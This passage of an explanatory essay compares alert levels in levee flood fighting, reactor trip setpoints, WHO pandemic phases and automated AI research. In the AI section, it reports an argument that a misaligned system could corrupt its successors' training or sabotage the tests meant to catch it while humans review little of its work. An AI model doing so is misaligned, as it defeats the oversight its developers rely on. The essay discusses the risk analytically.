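# Alert levels set below danger points: reactors, pandemics, volcanoes and automated AI research

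## What an alert level below a danger point has to do

An alert level is a defined state, short of disaster, that calls for specified attention or action. Reactor operators, health agencies and volcano observatories rely on alert levels because waiting for the disaster would leave them no time to act. Some AI researchers and policy specialists now want similar levels for AI systems that automate AI research.

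An alert level is defined relative to a danger point, the state at which serious harm starts or becomes impossible to prevent. The distance between the two is the margin, which may be measured in feet of water, degrees or hours of work. The margin protects people by giving them time to act. Warning time is the time from the alert to the danger point. Response time runs from the crossing of the alert level until protective action takes effect, and includes measuring, interpreting the measurement, deciding and acting.

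An alert level works only if the warning time is longer than the response time plus an allowance for measurement error. Without the allowance, a gauge that reads low would trigger the alert late and leave people less time to respond than they had planned for.

### A river gauge in New Orleans

The Mississippi at New Orleans illustrates this condition. Levees protect the city up to 20.0 feet on the Carrollton gauge, according to WWL-TV, so 20 feet can serve as the danger point. Labadens (2023), in *New Orleans District Corps of Engineers officially ends operations*, describes two alert levels that the US Army Corps of Engineers keeps below it. Phase I begins when the river reaches 11 feet and is still rising. Inspectors then check the levees once or twice a week for seepage, sliding earth and barges pushed too close. Digging within 1,500 feet of a levee has to stop unless the builders obtain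 a waiver. When the river reaches 15 feet and is still rising, Phase II begins, inspections become more frequent and the waivers end.

On April 7, 2025, the gauge stood at 6.6 feet, according to the National Weather Service's *Hydrologic Statement* (2025). A week later it stood at 11.66 feet, according to Labadens (2025) in *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers reactivates flood fight inspections along Mississippi River*. The river had risen about 5 feet in seven days, or 0.7 feet a day. At that pace, it would take a little over twelve days to rise the 9 feet from the start of Phase I to the top of the levees, and about seven days to rise the 5 feet from the start of Phase II.

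Whether twelve days is enough depends on the response. Suppose patrols pass twice a week, so that a new leak can go unnoticed for up to four days, and suppose engineers and a crew then need two days to assess it and ring it with sandbags. The response time is six days. An alert at 11 feet leaves about six days to spare. An alert at 15 feet would leave less than one, and a gauge that read half a foot low would use up most of that. (The Corps patrols more often above 15 feet, which shortens the response.)

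All of this assumes that the river keeps rising at the same rate. The forecast on April 14 was for a slower rise, to a crest of 16.5 feet on April 25. If the river had instead risen twice as fast, the twelve days would have shrunk to about six and the 11-foot level would barely have been enough, even though the margin in feet was the same.

The danger point may be wrong too. A levee can seep or slide before water reaches its top, which is what the inspectors are looking for. On a weak stretch, the real danger point may be some way below 20 feet, and nobody knows exactly where.

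American forecasters use the term "action stage" for a water height that calls for preparation. The National Weather Service's *Definitions and General Terminology* (2019) distinguishes it from flood stage, the height at which rising water begins to affect lives, property or commerce. Flood stage at New Orleans is 17 feet. In some places, floods come too quickly for an action stage to work. FEMA (2023), the US emergency management agency, cautions that where flash floods quickly follow heavy rain, people may not have time to protect their property and still get out safely, even with a warning.

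### Three ways to define a level

Instruments in a nuclear reactor track quantities such as pressure and temperature, and a reading that reaches a set value triggers an automatic shutdown, called a trip. Nobody has to decide whether to shut down at that moment, because engineers made that decision when they chose the trip setting and calculated its margin from instrument errors and delays. The design suits a hazard that people can measure continuously and understand well.

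For pandemics, the World Health Organization (WHO) has used phases defined by observed events, such as a new influenza virus spreading from person to person within a community. No instrument shows when a phase has been reached, so people have to find, confirm and report cases, which adds to the response time.

Volcano alert levels depend on expert judgement. Volcanologists look at earthquakes, ground movement and gas for signs of unrest, which is activity above a volcano's normal background and does not always lead to an eruption. The US Geological Survey then assigns one of four levels (normal, advisory, watch or warning). A watch issued for heightened unrest gives no fixed timescale for an eruption.

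### False alarms and late alarms

An alert level can fail in two ways. One is a false alarm, when no dangerous event follows the alert. The other is a missed or late alarm, when a dangerous event happens without an alert, or the alert comes too late for the response to work.

By that definition, New Orleans had a false alarm in 2023. The river passed 11 feet on March 9 and peaked at about 13.5 feet, and the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers inspected levees for nearly 47 days without a flood. The alert required some patrols and a pause in digging. An evacuation is far more disruptive. In February 2017, officials told people below Oroville Dam in California to leave because the emergency spillway might fail, but the flood never came. The lack of a flood does not make the order a mistake, since officials had to act on the evidence they had at the time. The Corps later studied the case, including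 the delay before the warning went out, which is part of the response time.

*Hydrologic Aspects of Flood Warning* (Dotson and Peters, 1990) measures the trade-off between the two errors. It uses 29 years of flow records from a small creek near Hastings, Nebraska, to work out what would have happened if an upstream gauge had triggered warnings for a point downstream, where 16 floods occurred. With the trigger at 200 cubic feet per second, the gauge would have set off 45 warnings. All 16 floods would have crossed the trigger, but the other 29 warnings would have been false, so only 36 percent would have been genuine. Even at this low setting, only 69 percent of the floods would have come with at least half an hour's notice, and in two cases the flood began downstream before the upstream flow reached the trigger. Raising the trigger to about 350 cubic feet per second increases the share of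 genuine warnings to 70 percent but cuts the share of floods with at least half an hour's notice to 53 percent.

The same thing happens wherever the early signs are ambiguous. In its first hours, a storm that will cause a flood looks much like one that will not. Forecasters can tell them apart by waiting, but that leaves less time to warn people. Dotson and Peters point out that a system that warned at the first sign of rain would give the longest possible notice but would predict a flood every time it rained.

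Better measurement reduces the trade-off between early warnings and false alarms. A different gauge on the same creek, with its trigger also set so that 70 percent of warnings were genuine, would have given half an hour's notice of only 31 percent of the floods. Forecasts can also give more notice, but the Queensland Government's *Appendix R Flood warning and evacuation* describes a conundrum: a longer evacuation needs an earlier warning, and earlier forecasts are less certain. Someone has to decide how much confidence a warning requires. The National Weather Service issues warnings when its confidence in an event exceeds 80 percent, so if its forecasters judge their confidence well, fewer than one warning in five should prove false.

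### Automated AI research and the feared feedback

AI research automation means AI systems doing work that human AI researchers and engineers used to do. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, distinguishes engineering work, such as writing code and fixing bugs, from the scientific work of forming hypotheses, designing experiments and dividing up computing power.

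Engineering has been the first part of AI research and development to be automated. AI agents now write more than 90 percent of the code added to the codebase of Anthropic, a leading AI company, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Agents led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Review is also being automated. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people look at about 50 of them. People still set the broad direction of research and make the major decisions about training and release.

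The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then run a model on the same tasks and estimate its horizon from the results. A model with a ten-hour horizon may itself take far less time than that, or more, to do a ten-hour task. On METR's original tasks, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since added tasks that take people far longer, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities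 are improving rapidly*.

An AI time horizon is a much rougher measure than a river gauge. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives one model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis and found the doubling time robust, but calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that shift equals nearly five months of warning. The scale is also uneven, since Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The measure works best where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models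 to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

The worry behind these measurements is a feedback loop, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* AI systems that get better and faster at AI research act like a larger research staff, which then builds still better AI systems, and these enlarge the staff again. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. If the loop is strong enough, years of progress could happen in months, which is called an intelligence explosion.

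The feedback from automating AI research may not be strong enough to keep progress accelerating. Chan and colleagues point out that improvements get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and a long training run takes months however capable its designers are. The central estimates they cite, from three areas of AI research, suggest that after full automation, growth in research labor would outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. For two of the three areas, though, the range of uncertainty includes the opposite result.

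According to Pistillo and colleagues' summary, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the finding as strong evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power could still limit it later.

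As with the river gauge, the case for an alert well before AI fully replaces human researchers is that the response is slow. Chan and colleagues note that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so a government that started only when progress took off would finish too late. The final stretch of automation may also be fast. If AI did nine tenths of the research work instantly, the human tenth would cap the overall speed-up at tenfold, and handing over half of that tenth would raise the cap to twentyfold. Each handover therefore speeds up research more than the one before, so competing companies gain the most from removing people when few are left. One researcher, in an interview for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), expected companies to "try to remove the humans, by all means."

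The danger point may come before AI fully replaces human researchers. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could corrupt the training of its successors or sabotage the tests meant to catch them. They argue that this could begin before any intelligence explosion, while people still do some of the work but check little of it.

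Many experts expect a less dramatic acceleration. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe thought that tasks AI cannot do would keep limiting progress, or that people would keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do. If they are right, an early alert will be a false alarm, and any slowdown it triggers will delay useful research. In a pilot study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites, forecasters gave an 18 percent chance that six years' progress would happen in two, even assuming that AI already outperformed people on month-long research projects.

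More data may not settle the argument in time. Toner and colleagues observe that each camp can explain away the other's evidence, and that figures on the hardest work, such as setting research strategy, may appear only shortly before full automation. An alert based on those figures would probably come late.

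## Calculating the margin for a reactor trip

Engineers calculate a reactor's trip setting by working backwards from the danger point. They first allow for what the reactor will do while the shutdown takes effect, then for possible instrument error.

### From the safety limit to the analytical limit

The danger point in this calculation is the safety limit, which US rule 10 CFR 50.36 defines as a limit on an important process variable, such as pressure, that protects the physical barriers against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. Where a variable has a safety limit, the plant must set the trip early enough for the automatic response to "correct the abnormal situation before a safety limit is exceeded," according to a draft guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014). A trip that begins only at the safety limit comes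 too late, because stopping a reactor takes time.

After the pressure crosses the trip value, it can keep rising while the sensor responds, the electronics pass on the signal and the control rods move into the core. Engineers therefore simulate accidents to find the analytical limit, the value at which protective action has to start for the reactor to stay within its safety limits. *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (Arnholt, 2011) describes the method that Babcock & Wilcox filed with the NRC for its planned mPower reactor. In that method, the analytical limit accounts for delays including those in the process itself, the instruments' response time and the time the control rods take to go in.

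In an invented example, suppose the pressure must stay below 1,100 pounds per square inch (psi), an accident makes it rise by 20 psi a second, and the rods take two seconds to stop the rise. The pressure climbs 40 psi in those two seconds. With an analytical limit of 1,047 psi, it would peak at 1,087 psi, which leaves 13 psi for errors in the simulation. If the rods took three seconds, the peak would be 1,107 psi and the engineers would have to lower the analytical limit. The 40 psi allows for response time, as the six days did in the levee example.

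Engineers have to count every delay exactly once. The NRC's 2014 draft includes some that are easy to forget, such as the lag in the pipe that leads to a sensor and the time a large gate valve needs to close. Under the draft, engineers would also note which delays the accident analysis already covers, so that they don't count them twice.

In a real plant, the two limits usually apply to different quantities, as an anonymous commenter explains in the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021). Sensors often cannot measure the quantity that has the safety limit. NRC staff gave the example of fuel temperature in a pressurized water reactor in draft replies to an earlier round of comments. The replies were written around 2015 and never issued, but the agency later released them in the *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*. The plant trips on other variables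 that it can measure, and the simulation relates those to fuel temperature.

The simulations usually include some extra margin, so a reactor that exceeds an analytical limit will not necessarily exceed the safety limit. The NRC staff declined to count on this margin because, they wrote, nobody had measured it and a plant may not behave linearly outside the range that the analysis covers.

### Allowing for instrument error

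An instrument set to trip at 1,000 psi may in fact trip at 990 or 1,010. Engineers know the setting, but the true pressure at the moment of the trip also depends on an error that they can describe only statistically. They therefore keep the setting below the analytical limit by at least the total error of the channel, meaning the whole chain from the sensor to the trip signal. (For a quantity that becomes dangerous when it falls, such as a water level, they keep the setting above the limit instead.)

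How the errors combine depends on their type. A random error is as likely to be high as low. If several random errors are also independent, with no common cause, engineers square each one, add the squares and take the square root. Independent errors of 3 psi and 4 psi combine to 5 psi rather than 7, because the two will seldom both be near their worst, in the same direction, at the same moment. Engineers add the squares because the variances of independent quantities add, and variance is proportional to the square of an error's typical size.

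A bias is an error that always goes in the same direction, so it cannot cancel out, and engineers add it in full. If they know its size and direction, they can often remove it by recalibrating the instrument. If they do not know the direction, Arnholt tells them to assume the worse one. They also add random errors that share a cause directly to each other, before combining the total with the other random errors by the square-root method. In its 2014 draft, the NRC accepts that method only for errors that are statistically independent and adequately covered by a normal distribution (a bell curve).

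Engineers also have to estimate the size of each error from a limited number of tests. They usually apply the "95/95" criterion, which requires a range wide enough to give 95 percent confidence that it contains at least 95 percent of the errors the instrument will make. With fewer tests, the range has to be wider.

### A worked example

Arnholt works through an example using a generic pressure channel. A sensor in a building with mild conditions feeds a digital protection system. The sensor's calibrated range runs from 100 to 1,200 psi, a span of 1,100 psi, and the analytical limit is 1,047.0 psi. Arnholt assumes the channel has no biases and its errors are independent.

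| Source of error | Percent of span | psi | psi squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings (heat, humidity, radiation, vibration) | 2.50 | 27.50 | 756.25 |
| Sensor drift between calibrations | 1.25 | 13.75 | 189.06 |
| Tolerance allowed when calibrating | 0.50 | 5.50 | 30.25 |
| Sensor accuracy | 0.25 | 2.75 | 7.56 |
| Accuracy of the digital system | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| Test equipment | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
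| Power supply | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Total | | | 985.11 |

The square root of 985.11 is 31.4, so the allowance for instrument error is 31.4 psi. Adding the seven errors directly would have given 51.8 psi. Subtracting 31.4 psi from 1,047.0 psi gives a limiting trip setting of 1,015.6 psi, the highest setting that still allows for the known errors.

Arnholt then subtracts a further 55 psi, or 5 percent of the span, from that setting to get a nominal trip setting of 960.6 psi, the value technicians aim for. The 55 psi comes from engineering judgement rather than a formula. Arnholt says it covers rounding and helps avoid unnecessary trips, but the second reason is hard to follow, since a lower setting is closer to normal operation and should cause more of them. The nominal setting is 86.4 psi below the analytical limit, and the error calculation accounts for only a little over a third of that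 difference.

The table also shows where better equipment would help. Because the errors are squared, the two largest account for most of the allowance. Without the other five, the allowance would still be 30.7 psi, but halving the error from the surroundings would cut it to 20.4 psi.

If the sensor also had a bias and always read 10 psi low, the bias should be added in full, which would raise the allowance from 31.4 to 41.4 psi. An engineer who mistook the bias for a random error and put it under the square root would get an allowance of only 32.9 psi, and the limiting setting would be 8.5 psi too high.

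### Periodic tests and drift

Drift is the change in an instrument that comes with time alone, and it was an early worry for the industry. In 1975 the body now called the International Society of Automation (ISA) set up a committee to study it, and the US standard for trip settings grew out of that committee's work. In its current guide, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), the NRC says that plants had allowed too little for drift and for changing conditions, and that some may have run outside their permitted values as a result.

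Technicians therefore test each channel at intervals and note the value at which it trips. The allowable value is the highest result that still gives adequate assurance that the channel would trip before the analytical limit in an accident. Arnholt calculates it by combining only the errors that can show up in a test, which come from drift, accuracy, calibration tolerance and test equipment, and leaves out the effects of heat and radiation. The combined error is 15.1 psi, and adding this to the nominal setting gives an allowable value of 975.7 psi. Duke Energy did a similar calculation for a high water level in a steam generator, adding a tolerance of 1.16 percent to a setting of 75 percent of the gauge's span to get an allowable value of 76.16 percent.

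In Arnholt's example, a channel that trips at 963 psi is within the calibration tolerance of 5.5 psi, and the technicians can leave it alone. One that trips at 970 psi has moved no more than expected, so they reset it. One that trips at 980 psi is above the allowable value, so they must recalibrate it, and engineers must assess whether it was still fit for use. The reactor is still protected, since 980 psi is 67 psi below the analytical limit, but the instrument has moved further than predicted.

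A channel that trips at 940 psi would shut the reactor down early, but it has moved by more than 20 psi, and the cause could push it the other way next time. An allowable value catches only movement towards danger, so the NRC's 2021 guide favours checking that a channel is working properly with a band on both sides of the expected value. A narrower band catches more faults but also flags more healthy instruments. In 2014 NRC staff recommended a band that covers 95 percent of normal movement, so about one test in twenty would wrongly flag a healthy channel.

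How drift builds up has long been disputed. A manufacturer may state a drift of 0.25 percent of span per six months for a sensor that will run for 24 months between calibrations. If the drift keeps going in one direction, it adds up to 1 percent over the four periods. If each period's drift is independent of the last, the square-root rule gives 0.5 percent. Arnholt uses the square-root rule, while the NRC's 2014 draft called for straight addition.

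The industry objected in a letter from the Nuclear Energy Institute, whose members include every licensed operator of a US commercial nuclear plant. Hutchins (2014) wrote in *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1141* that extending a short-term drift figure over a long interval can produce an allowance that is far too large. Duke Energy added in one of the enclosed comments that this is not always the cautious choice, because a generous drift figure also widens the band for periodic tests and can hide a failing instrument. In their unissued replies, NRC staff accepted that a plant might justify another method, but doubted that it would be the square-root method.

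If the time between calibrations of the pressure channel doubled, straight addition of the drift would raise the total allowance from 31.4 to 39.4 psi, while the square-root rule would raise it to 34.3 psi, about 5 psi less. The NRC's 2021 guide describes the disagreement without prescribing either formula, but it quotes a sensible principle from the industry standard, which is to err toward a larger allowance when setting the trip and a smaller one when judging a test.

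### Operating limits below the trip

Operators try to keep the plant well away from its trip settings. The gap between the top of the normal range and the trip setting is the operating margin, which has to be wide enough for signal noise and the plant's ordinary fluctuations. If normal pressure in Arnholt's example went up to 940 psi (he gives no figure), the operating margin would be 20.6 psi. Lowering the trip setting for extra caution would shrink this margin. Where there is too little room for both the extra caution and the operating margin, the NRC's 2014 draft advises plants to buy more accurate instruments or calibrate them more often, and strongly discourages cutting the allowance for error.

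The rules also contain a slower kind of limit, the "limiting condition for operation", which is the lowest level of equipment function or performance that safe operation requires. These conditions cover the trip channels themselves, among other things. If a plant doesn't meet one, 10 CFR 50.36 requires the operator to shut down the reactor or follow a remedial action permitted by the plant's technical specifications (the operating rules attached to its licence) until the plant meets the condition again.

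The technical specifications typically set a deadline for the remedial action, in hours or days depending on how much protection the plant has lost. The plant can keep running while technicians repair one of several trip channels, but the deadline limits how long it runs with part of its protection missing, in case an accident happens during that time. If the technicians miss the deadline, the operators normally have to shut the plant down, even if no pressure or temperature has come near a trip setting.

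### The dispute over 2.5 percent

Nobody can make a late trip impossible, so someone has to decide how unlikely it should be. The NRC's 2014 draft used the 95/95 criterion to calculate that a channel at its limiting setting has at most a 2.5 percent chance of tripping too late because of measurement error. If 95 percent of errors fall within the allowance, 5 percent fall outside it. Half of those make the reactor trip early, which is safe, and the other half let it pass the analytical limit before it trips. Broken equipment and faulty software would add to the chance of a late trip.

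The Nuclear Energy Institute replied that the accepted figure was 5 percent. Hutchins pointed to a method using that figure that the NRC had already approved. The argument is that only errors in one direction matter, so the whole 5 percent can lie on that side. If the errors follow a bell curve, this means keeping the setting 1.645 standard deviations from the analytical limit instead of about two. In Arnholt's example, the allowance would shrink from 31.4 to 25.8 psi and the limiting setting would rise from 1,015.6 to 1,021.2 psi.

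NRC staff answered that they had never required 2.5 percent. The figure followed from the industry's own standard, which put the limiting setting below the analytical limit by at least the full allowance for error. They also estimated that the change would raise the chance of a late trip by a factor of about 7.85 in a protection system that trips when two of its four channels signal a trip. Such a system trips late only if at least three channels are late. If the channels' errors are independent, the chance of this is about 1 in 16,300 at 2.5 percent per channel and 1 in 2,100 at 5 percent, which is consistent with the staff's estimate.

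Both sides had a point. Doubling the error rate of each channel does much more than double the risk for the whole system. But the 5.6 psi in dispute is small next to the 55 psi that Arnholt adds by judgement. With that addition, the nominal setting is about five and a half standard deviations below the analytical limit. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, the chance that they cause a late trip is less than one in ten million, though no one has enough test data to confirm that the curve holds that far out. The dispute matters most for plants that have no room for this extra margin and must run close to their limiting settings.

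Several commenters objected to the 95/95 criterion on more practical grounds. They said that manufacturers often cannot show that their data meet it, and that with few tests the required range can grow so wide that the trip setting ends up inside the normal operating range. NRC staff replied that 95/95 was a desirable goal and that they would accept the best available data with a documented reason. NuScale Power, a reactor designer, warned against applying the criterion to the values at which operators act by hand in an emergency, because it could lead them to act too soon. The NRC staff agreed that best estimates may suit some of those decisions better.

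The NRC dropped the 2014 draft, which had drawn more than 600 comments, when ISA began a major revision of the industry standard. A second draft led to Regulatory Guide 1.105, Revision 4, in February 2021, in which the NRC endorses the 2018 edition of the standard without exceptions. In the previous revision, it had endorsed an older edition with exceptions and clarifications, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1999). The 2014 draft's main author formally disagreed with two aspects of its replacement.

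Revision 4 settled how certain engineers must be about each random error by requiring the estimate to meet the 95/95 criterion. Where there are too few data for that, engineers must use a bounding value, one large enough to cover the likely errors, and document their reasons. The standard still puts the limiting setting below the analytical limit by the full allowance. But the guide gives no figure for the acceptable chance of a late trip, so it adopts neither 2.5 nor 5 percent. The guide is also not binding, so plants may use other methods if they can show that these satisfy the regulations. The NRC has said it does not intend to use the guide to impose changes on existing plants.

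### What the calculation depends on

The method needs a numerical danger point. Reactor engineers have one because they understand the physics well enough to simulate an accident and calculate how far the pressure or temperature would go. The same calculation would not be possible for a weak stretch of the New Orleans levees, because nobody knows its danger point.

It also needs a quantity that instruments can measure while there is still time to act. This can be a substitute for the quantity that causes the harm, as when pressure stands in for fuel temperature, as long as the simulation gets the relationship between the two right. If it doesn't, the reactor will trip at the wrong moment even if the pressure gauge is perfectly accurate.

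Calculating the margin also requires instruments that people can test. Technicians can apply a known pressure to a sensor, compare the reading, and repeat the test months later to see how far the sensor has drifted. They can test far less often how an instrument performs in an earthquake or a severe accident, so the NRC's 2014 draft uses bounding estimates for those conditions. When a test result does not fit the calculation, the draft calls for engineers to re-examine the calculation as well as the instrument. It also calls for a method explicit enough that analysts working independently would reach the same limits for the same instrument.

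## Defining levels by observed spread in the WHO pandemic phases

WHO's pandemic phases, unlike a reactor trip, depend on events that people have to observe and report. WHO published its first pandemic plan in 1999, two years after laboratories detected H5N1 avian influenza in people in Hong Kong. It revised the plan in 2005 and again in April 2009, as a pandemic was beginning.

### The six phases of 2009

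An influenza pandemic can start when a virus to which most people have no immunity begins to pass easily from person to person. The table shows the 2009 phases as they appear in WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). In it, a committee of outside experts led by Harvey Fineberg reviewed WHO's handling of the 2009 pandemic.

| Phase | Defining observation | Estimated chance of a pandemic | Main action |
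|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No influenza virus circulating in animals is known to have infected people | Uncertain | Write and rehearse national plans |
| 2 | An animal virus is known to have infected people | Uncertain | As in phase 1 |
| 3 | Scattered human cases or small clusters, without enough spread between people to sustain community outbreaks | Uncertain | As in phase 1 |
| 4 | Verified spread between people that can sustain community outbreaks | Medium to high | Rapid containment in affected countries; others get ready |
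| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region | High to certain | Affected countries carry out their pandemic plans; others prepare to do so imminently |
| 6 | The same, plus sustained community outbreaks in at least one country in another WHO region | Pandemic in progress | As in phase 5 |

The move to phase 4 required investigators to verify that the virus could keep spreading between people. The moves to phases 5 and 6 depended on geographic spread, first to a second country and then to another of WHO's six regions, and could happen without any further change in the virus.

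The six phases had only three sets of main actions, since phases 1 to 3 all called for the same preparations and phases 5 and 6 called for the same response in affected countries. Fineberg's committee called the structure needlessly complex and considered the phases more useful for planning than for managing a response.

In the 1999 scale, phase 0 covered everything before a pandemic, with separate preparedness levels for a first report of a new virus in a person, confirmed human infection and confirmed spread between people. Phase 1 was the start of the pandemic, and phases 2 to 5 covered its wider spread, later waves and end. To declare phase 1, WHO would have needed to see several outbreaks in at least one country and spread to other countries. Unlike the later scales, the 1999 scale also required signs that serious illness and death were likely in at least one part of the population.

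The 2005 plan introduced six phases. Phases 4 and 5 both described localized spread between people, but phase 5 meant larger clusters, a sign that the virus had adapted better to humans. The plan's example for phase 4 was a cluster of fewer than 25 cases lasting less than two weeks, and its example for phase 5 was a cluster of 25 to 50 cases lasting two to four weeks. Phase 6 meant sustained transmission in the general population. An outbreak spreading steadily through one country could have counted as phase 6 under the 2005 wording but only phase 4 under the 2009 wording. Nicholas Phin, a British public health official, wrote in *Definition of pandemic influenza* (2011), a round table in WHO's *Bulletin*, that issuing the revision just as the pandemic started caused confusion.

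### Phase 4 and the attempt to contain a virus at its source

WHO placed phase 4 at sustained community outbreaks because it hoped a pandemic could still be stopped at that point. A smaller cluster might die out by itself, and once several countries had outbreaks, the virus would be in too many places to contain. At phase 4, WHO and the affected country could consider "rapid containment", in which health workers would isolate the sick, quarantine their contacts, restrict movement and give antiviral drugs to large numbers of people around the outbreak.

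Planners estimated that they would have at most three weeks for doctors to notice the outbreak, laboratories to identify the virus, officials to decide to act and teams to deliver the drugs. For this purpose, the danger point came when the virus had spread too widely to contain, which would be long before most of the deaths.

Two computer modeling studies published in 2005 supported the plan. Both tested how transmissible a virus could be and still be contained. They measured transmissibility by the basic reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune and nobody intervenes. An outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average, so containment has to prevent more than 44 percent of infections if the number is 1.8 (0.8 out of every 1.8), and more than 37.5 percent if it is 1.6.

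Ferguson and colleagues (2005), in *Strategies for containing an emerging influenza pandemic in Southeast Asia*, simulated 85 million people in Thailand and a strip of the neighbouring countries. They concluded that giving antiviral drugs to people near each case and taking measures such as closing schools and workplaces could eliminate a virus with a reproduction number below 1.8. This would take about 3 million courses, and health workers would have to reach more than 90 percent of the targeted people, preferably within 48 hours of each case.

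In *Containing pandemic influenza at the source*, Longini and colleagues (2005) simulated a rural population of 500,000 in Southeast Asia. They found that 100,000 to 1 million courses of antiviral drugs had a high probability of containing an outbreak if the reproduction number was below 1.6. Vaccinating people beforehand raised the limit to 2.1, and adding quarantine raised it to 2.4.

These limits looked encouraging compared with estimates for past pandemics. Fineberg's committee cited estimates of 1.5 to 1.8 for the 1918 pandemic, 1.5 for 1957 and 1.3 to 1.6 for 1968. WHO obtained a donated stockpile of 3 million courses of the antiviral drug oseltamivir, wrote a containment protocol and ran regional workshops.

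The weak point of both models was their assumption that somebody would notice the first outbreak quickly. That was plausible for H5N1, which had killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections, so a rural outbreak would have been conspicuous. But a virus that gave most people ordinary flu symptoms could spread for weeks before anyone looked for it.

### From phase 4 to phase 6 in 2009

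The 2009 pandemic began with such a virus. The first cases of a new H1N1 influenza appeared in Mexico in February and early March, and health officials took them for the end of the normal flu season. By April 6, they had counted 444 cases of respiratory illness in La Gloria, a pig-farming community of about 2,600 people. On April 12, Mexico reported that the outbreak might be an international emergency. Meanwhile, US laboratories found a new virus in two sick children in California. On April 23, laboratories in Canada and the United States confirmed that the Mexican and Californian viruses were the same.

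WHO then acted within days. On April 25, its Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared an international health emergency, a legal designation separate from the phases. Her expert advisers wanted more information before changing the phase, which stayed at 3. She raised it to phase 4 on April 27 and to phase 5 on April 29, by which time nine countries had confirmed 148 cases.

On the day it recommended phase 4, the Emergency Committee also advised that containment was no longer possible. The virus had been circulating for about two months, at least twice the planners' window. Noticing the outbreak and identifying the virus had taken nearly all of the response time. WHO took only four days to go from the laboratory match to phase 4, so a faster committee would have made little difference.

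The virus might have been containable if someone had detected it early. Fraser and colleagues (2009), in *Pandemic potential of a strain of influenza A (H1N1)*, estimated its reproduction number at 1.4 to 1.6, within the limits of both models. But the models assumed an outbreak in one area of Southeast Asia, and this virus had reached several parts of Mexico before anyone identified it.

Phase 6 took much longer. WHO declared it on June 11, 43 days after phase 5, when 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases. At WHO's annual assembly in May, Britain, Japan and other countries had asked it to consider severity before declaring a pandemic. The label mattered in practice because about three quarters of countries had pandemic plans when the virus appeared, many organized around WHO's phases, and some countries had advance contracts with vaccine manufacturers that phase 6 would trigger.

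A single global number was also a poor guide to national action. Britain found its first cases in late April, while other countries had none for weeks afterward. Phin wrote that the WHO phases had proved unhelpful in Britain, and in 2011 the British government proposed a new set of stages that were not linked to them.

### Spread without severity

The phases measured how far a virus had spread, regardless of how sick it made people. Leaving out severity mattered little while planners expected H5N1, because they could assume that a pandemic would be deadly. H1N1 met the definition of a pandemic, but the vast majority of patients did not need hospital treatment. A pandemic did follow the alert, but many governments had prepared their response for a far worse one.

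Adding severity to the phases would have been difficult, because early evidence was alarming and contradictory. A study of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals up to June 1, 2009, found that 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those died. Phin recalls that people were still quoting fatality rates of 0.3 to 2.5 percent of confirmed cases in September. Those rates ranged from slightly higher than in the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, which killed less than 0.2 percent of those who fell ill, to as high as in 1918, when an estimated 2 to 3 percent died. Early rates tend to be too high, because people with mild symptoms seldom get tested.

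By August 2010, laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, though the true number may be much higher because many people died without being tested. In the United States, presidential advisers had said that 30,000 to 90,000 people could die, and the middle and upper figures were about five times too high. About 87 percent of the Americans who died were under 65, and working adults were 12 times as likely to die as in a typical flu season.

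A commentary in *Definition of pandemic influenza* argues for continuing to define a pandemic by its spread and using a separate severity index to decide on vaccines. With such an index, governments might have ordered far less vaccine, or none. Fineberg's committee also recommended measuring severity separately, but it found that severity remained very uncertain well after countries had to place their vaccine orders. An index might have helped countries revise their plans later, but it could not have settled their first decision about what to order.

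In the same round table, Angus Nicoll of the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control suggests a partial solution to this problem. He writes that accurate fatality rates are rarely available early, but the strain on hospitals shows quickly. In 2009, reports from New York and Melbourne of mostly mild illness, with some very severe cases, helped European officials judge how strongly to respond.

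### The Council of Europe's charge and the Fineberg review

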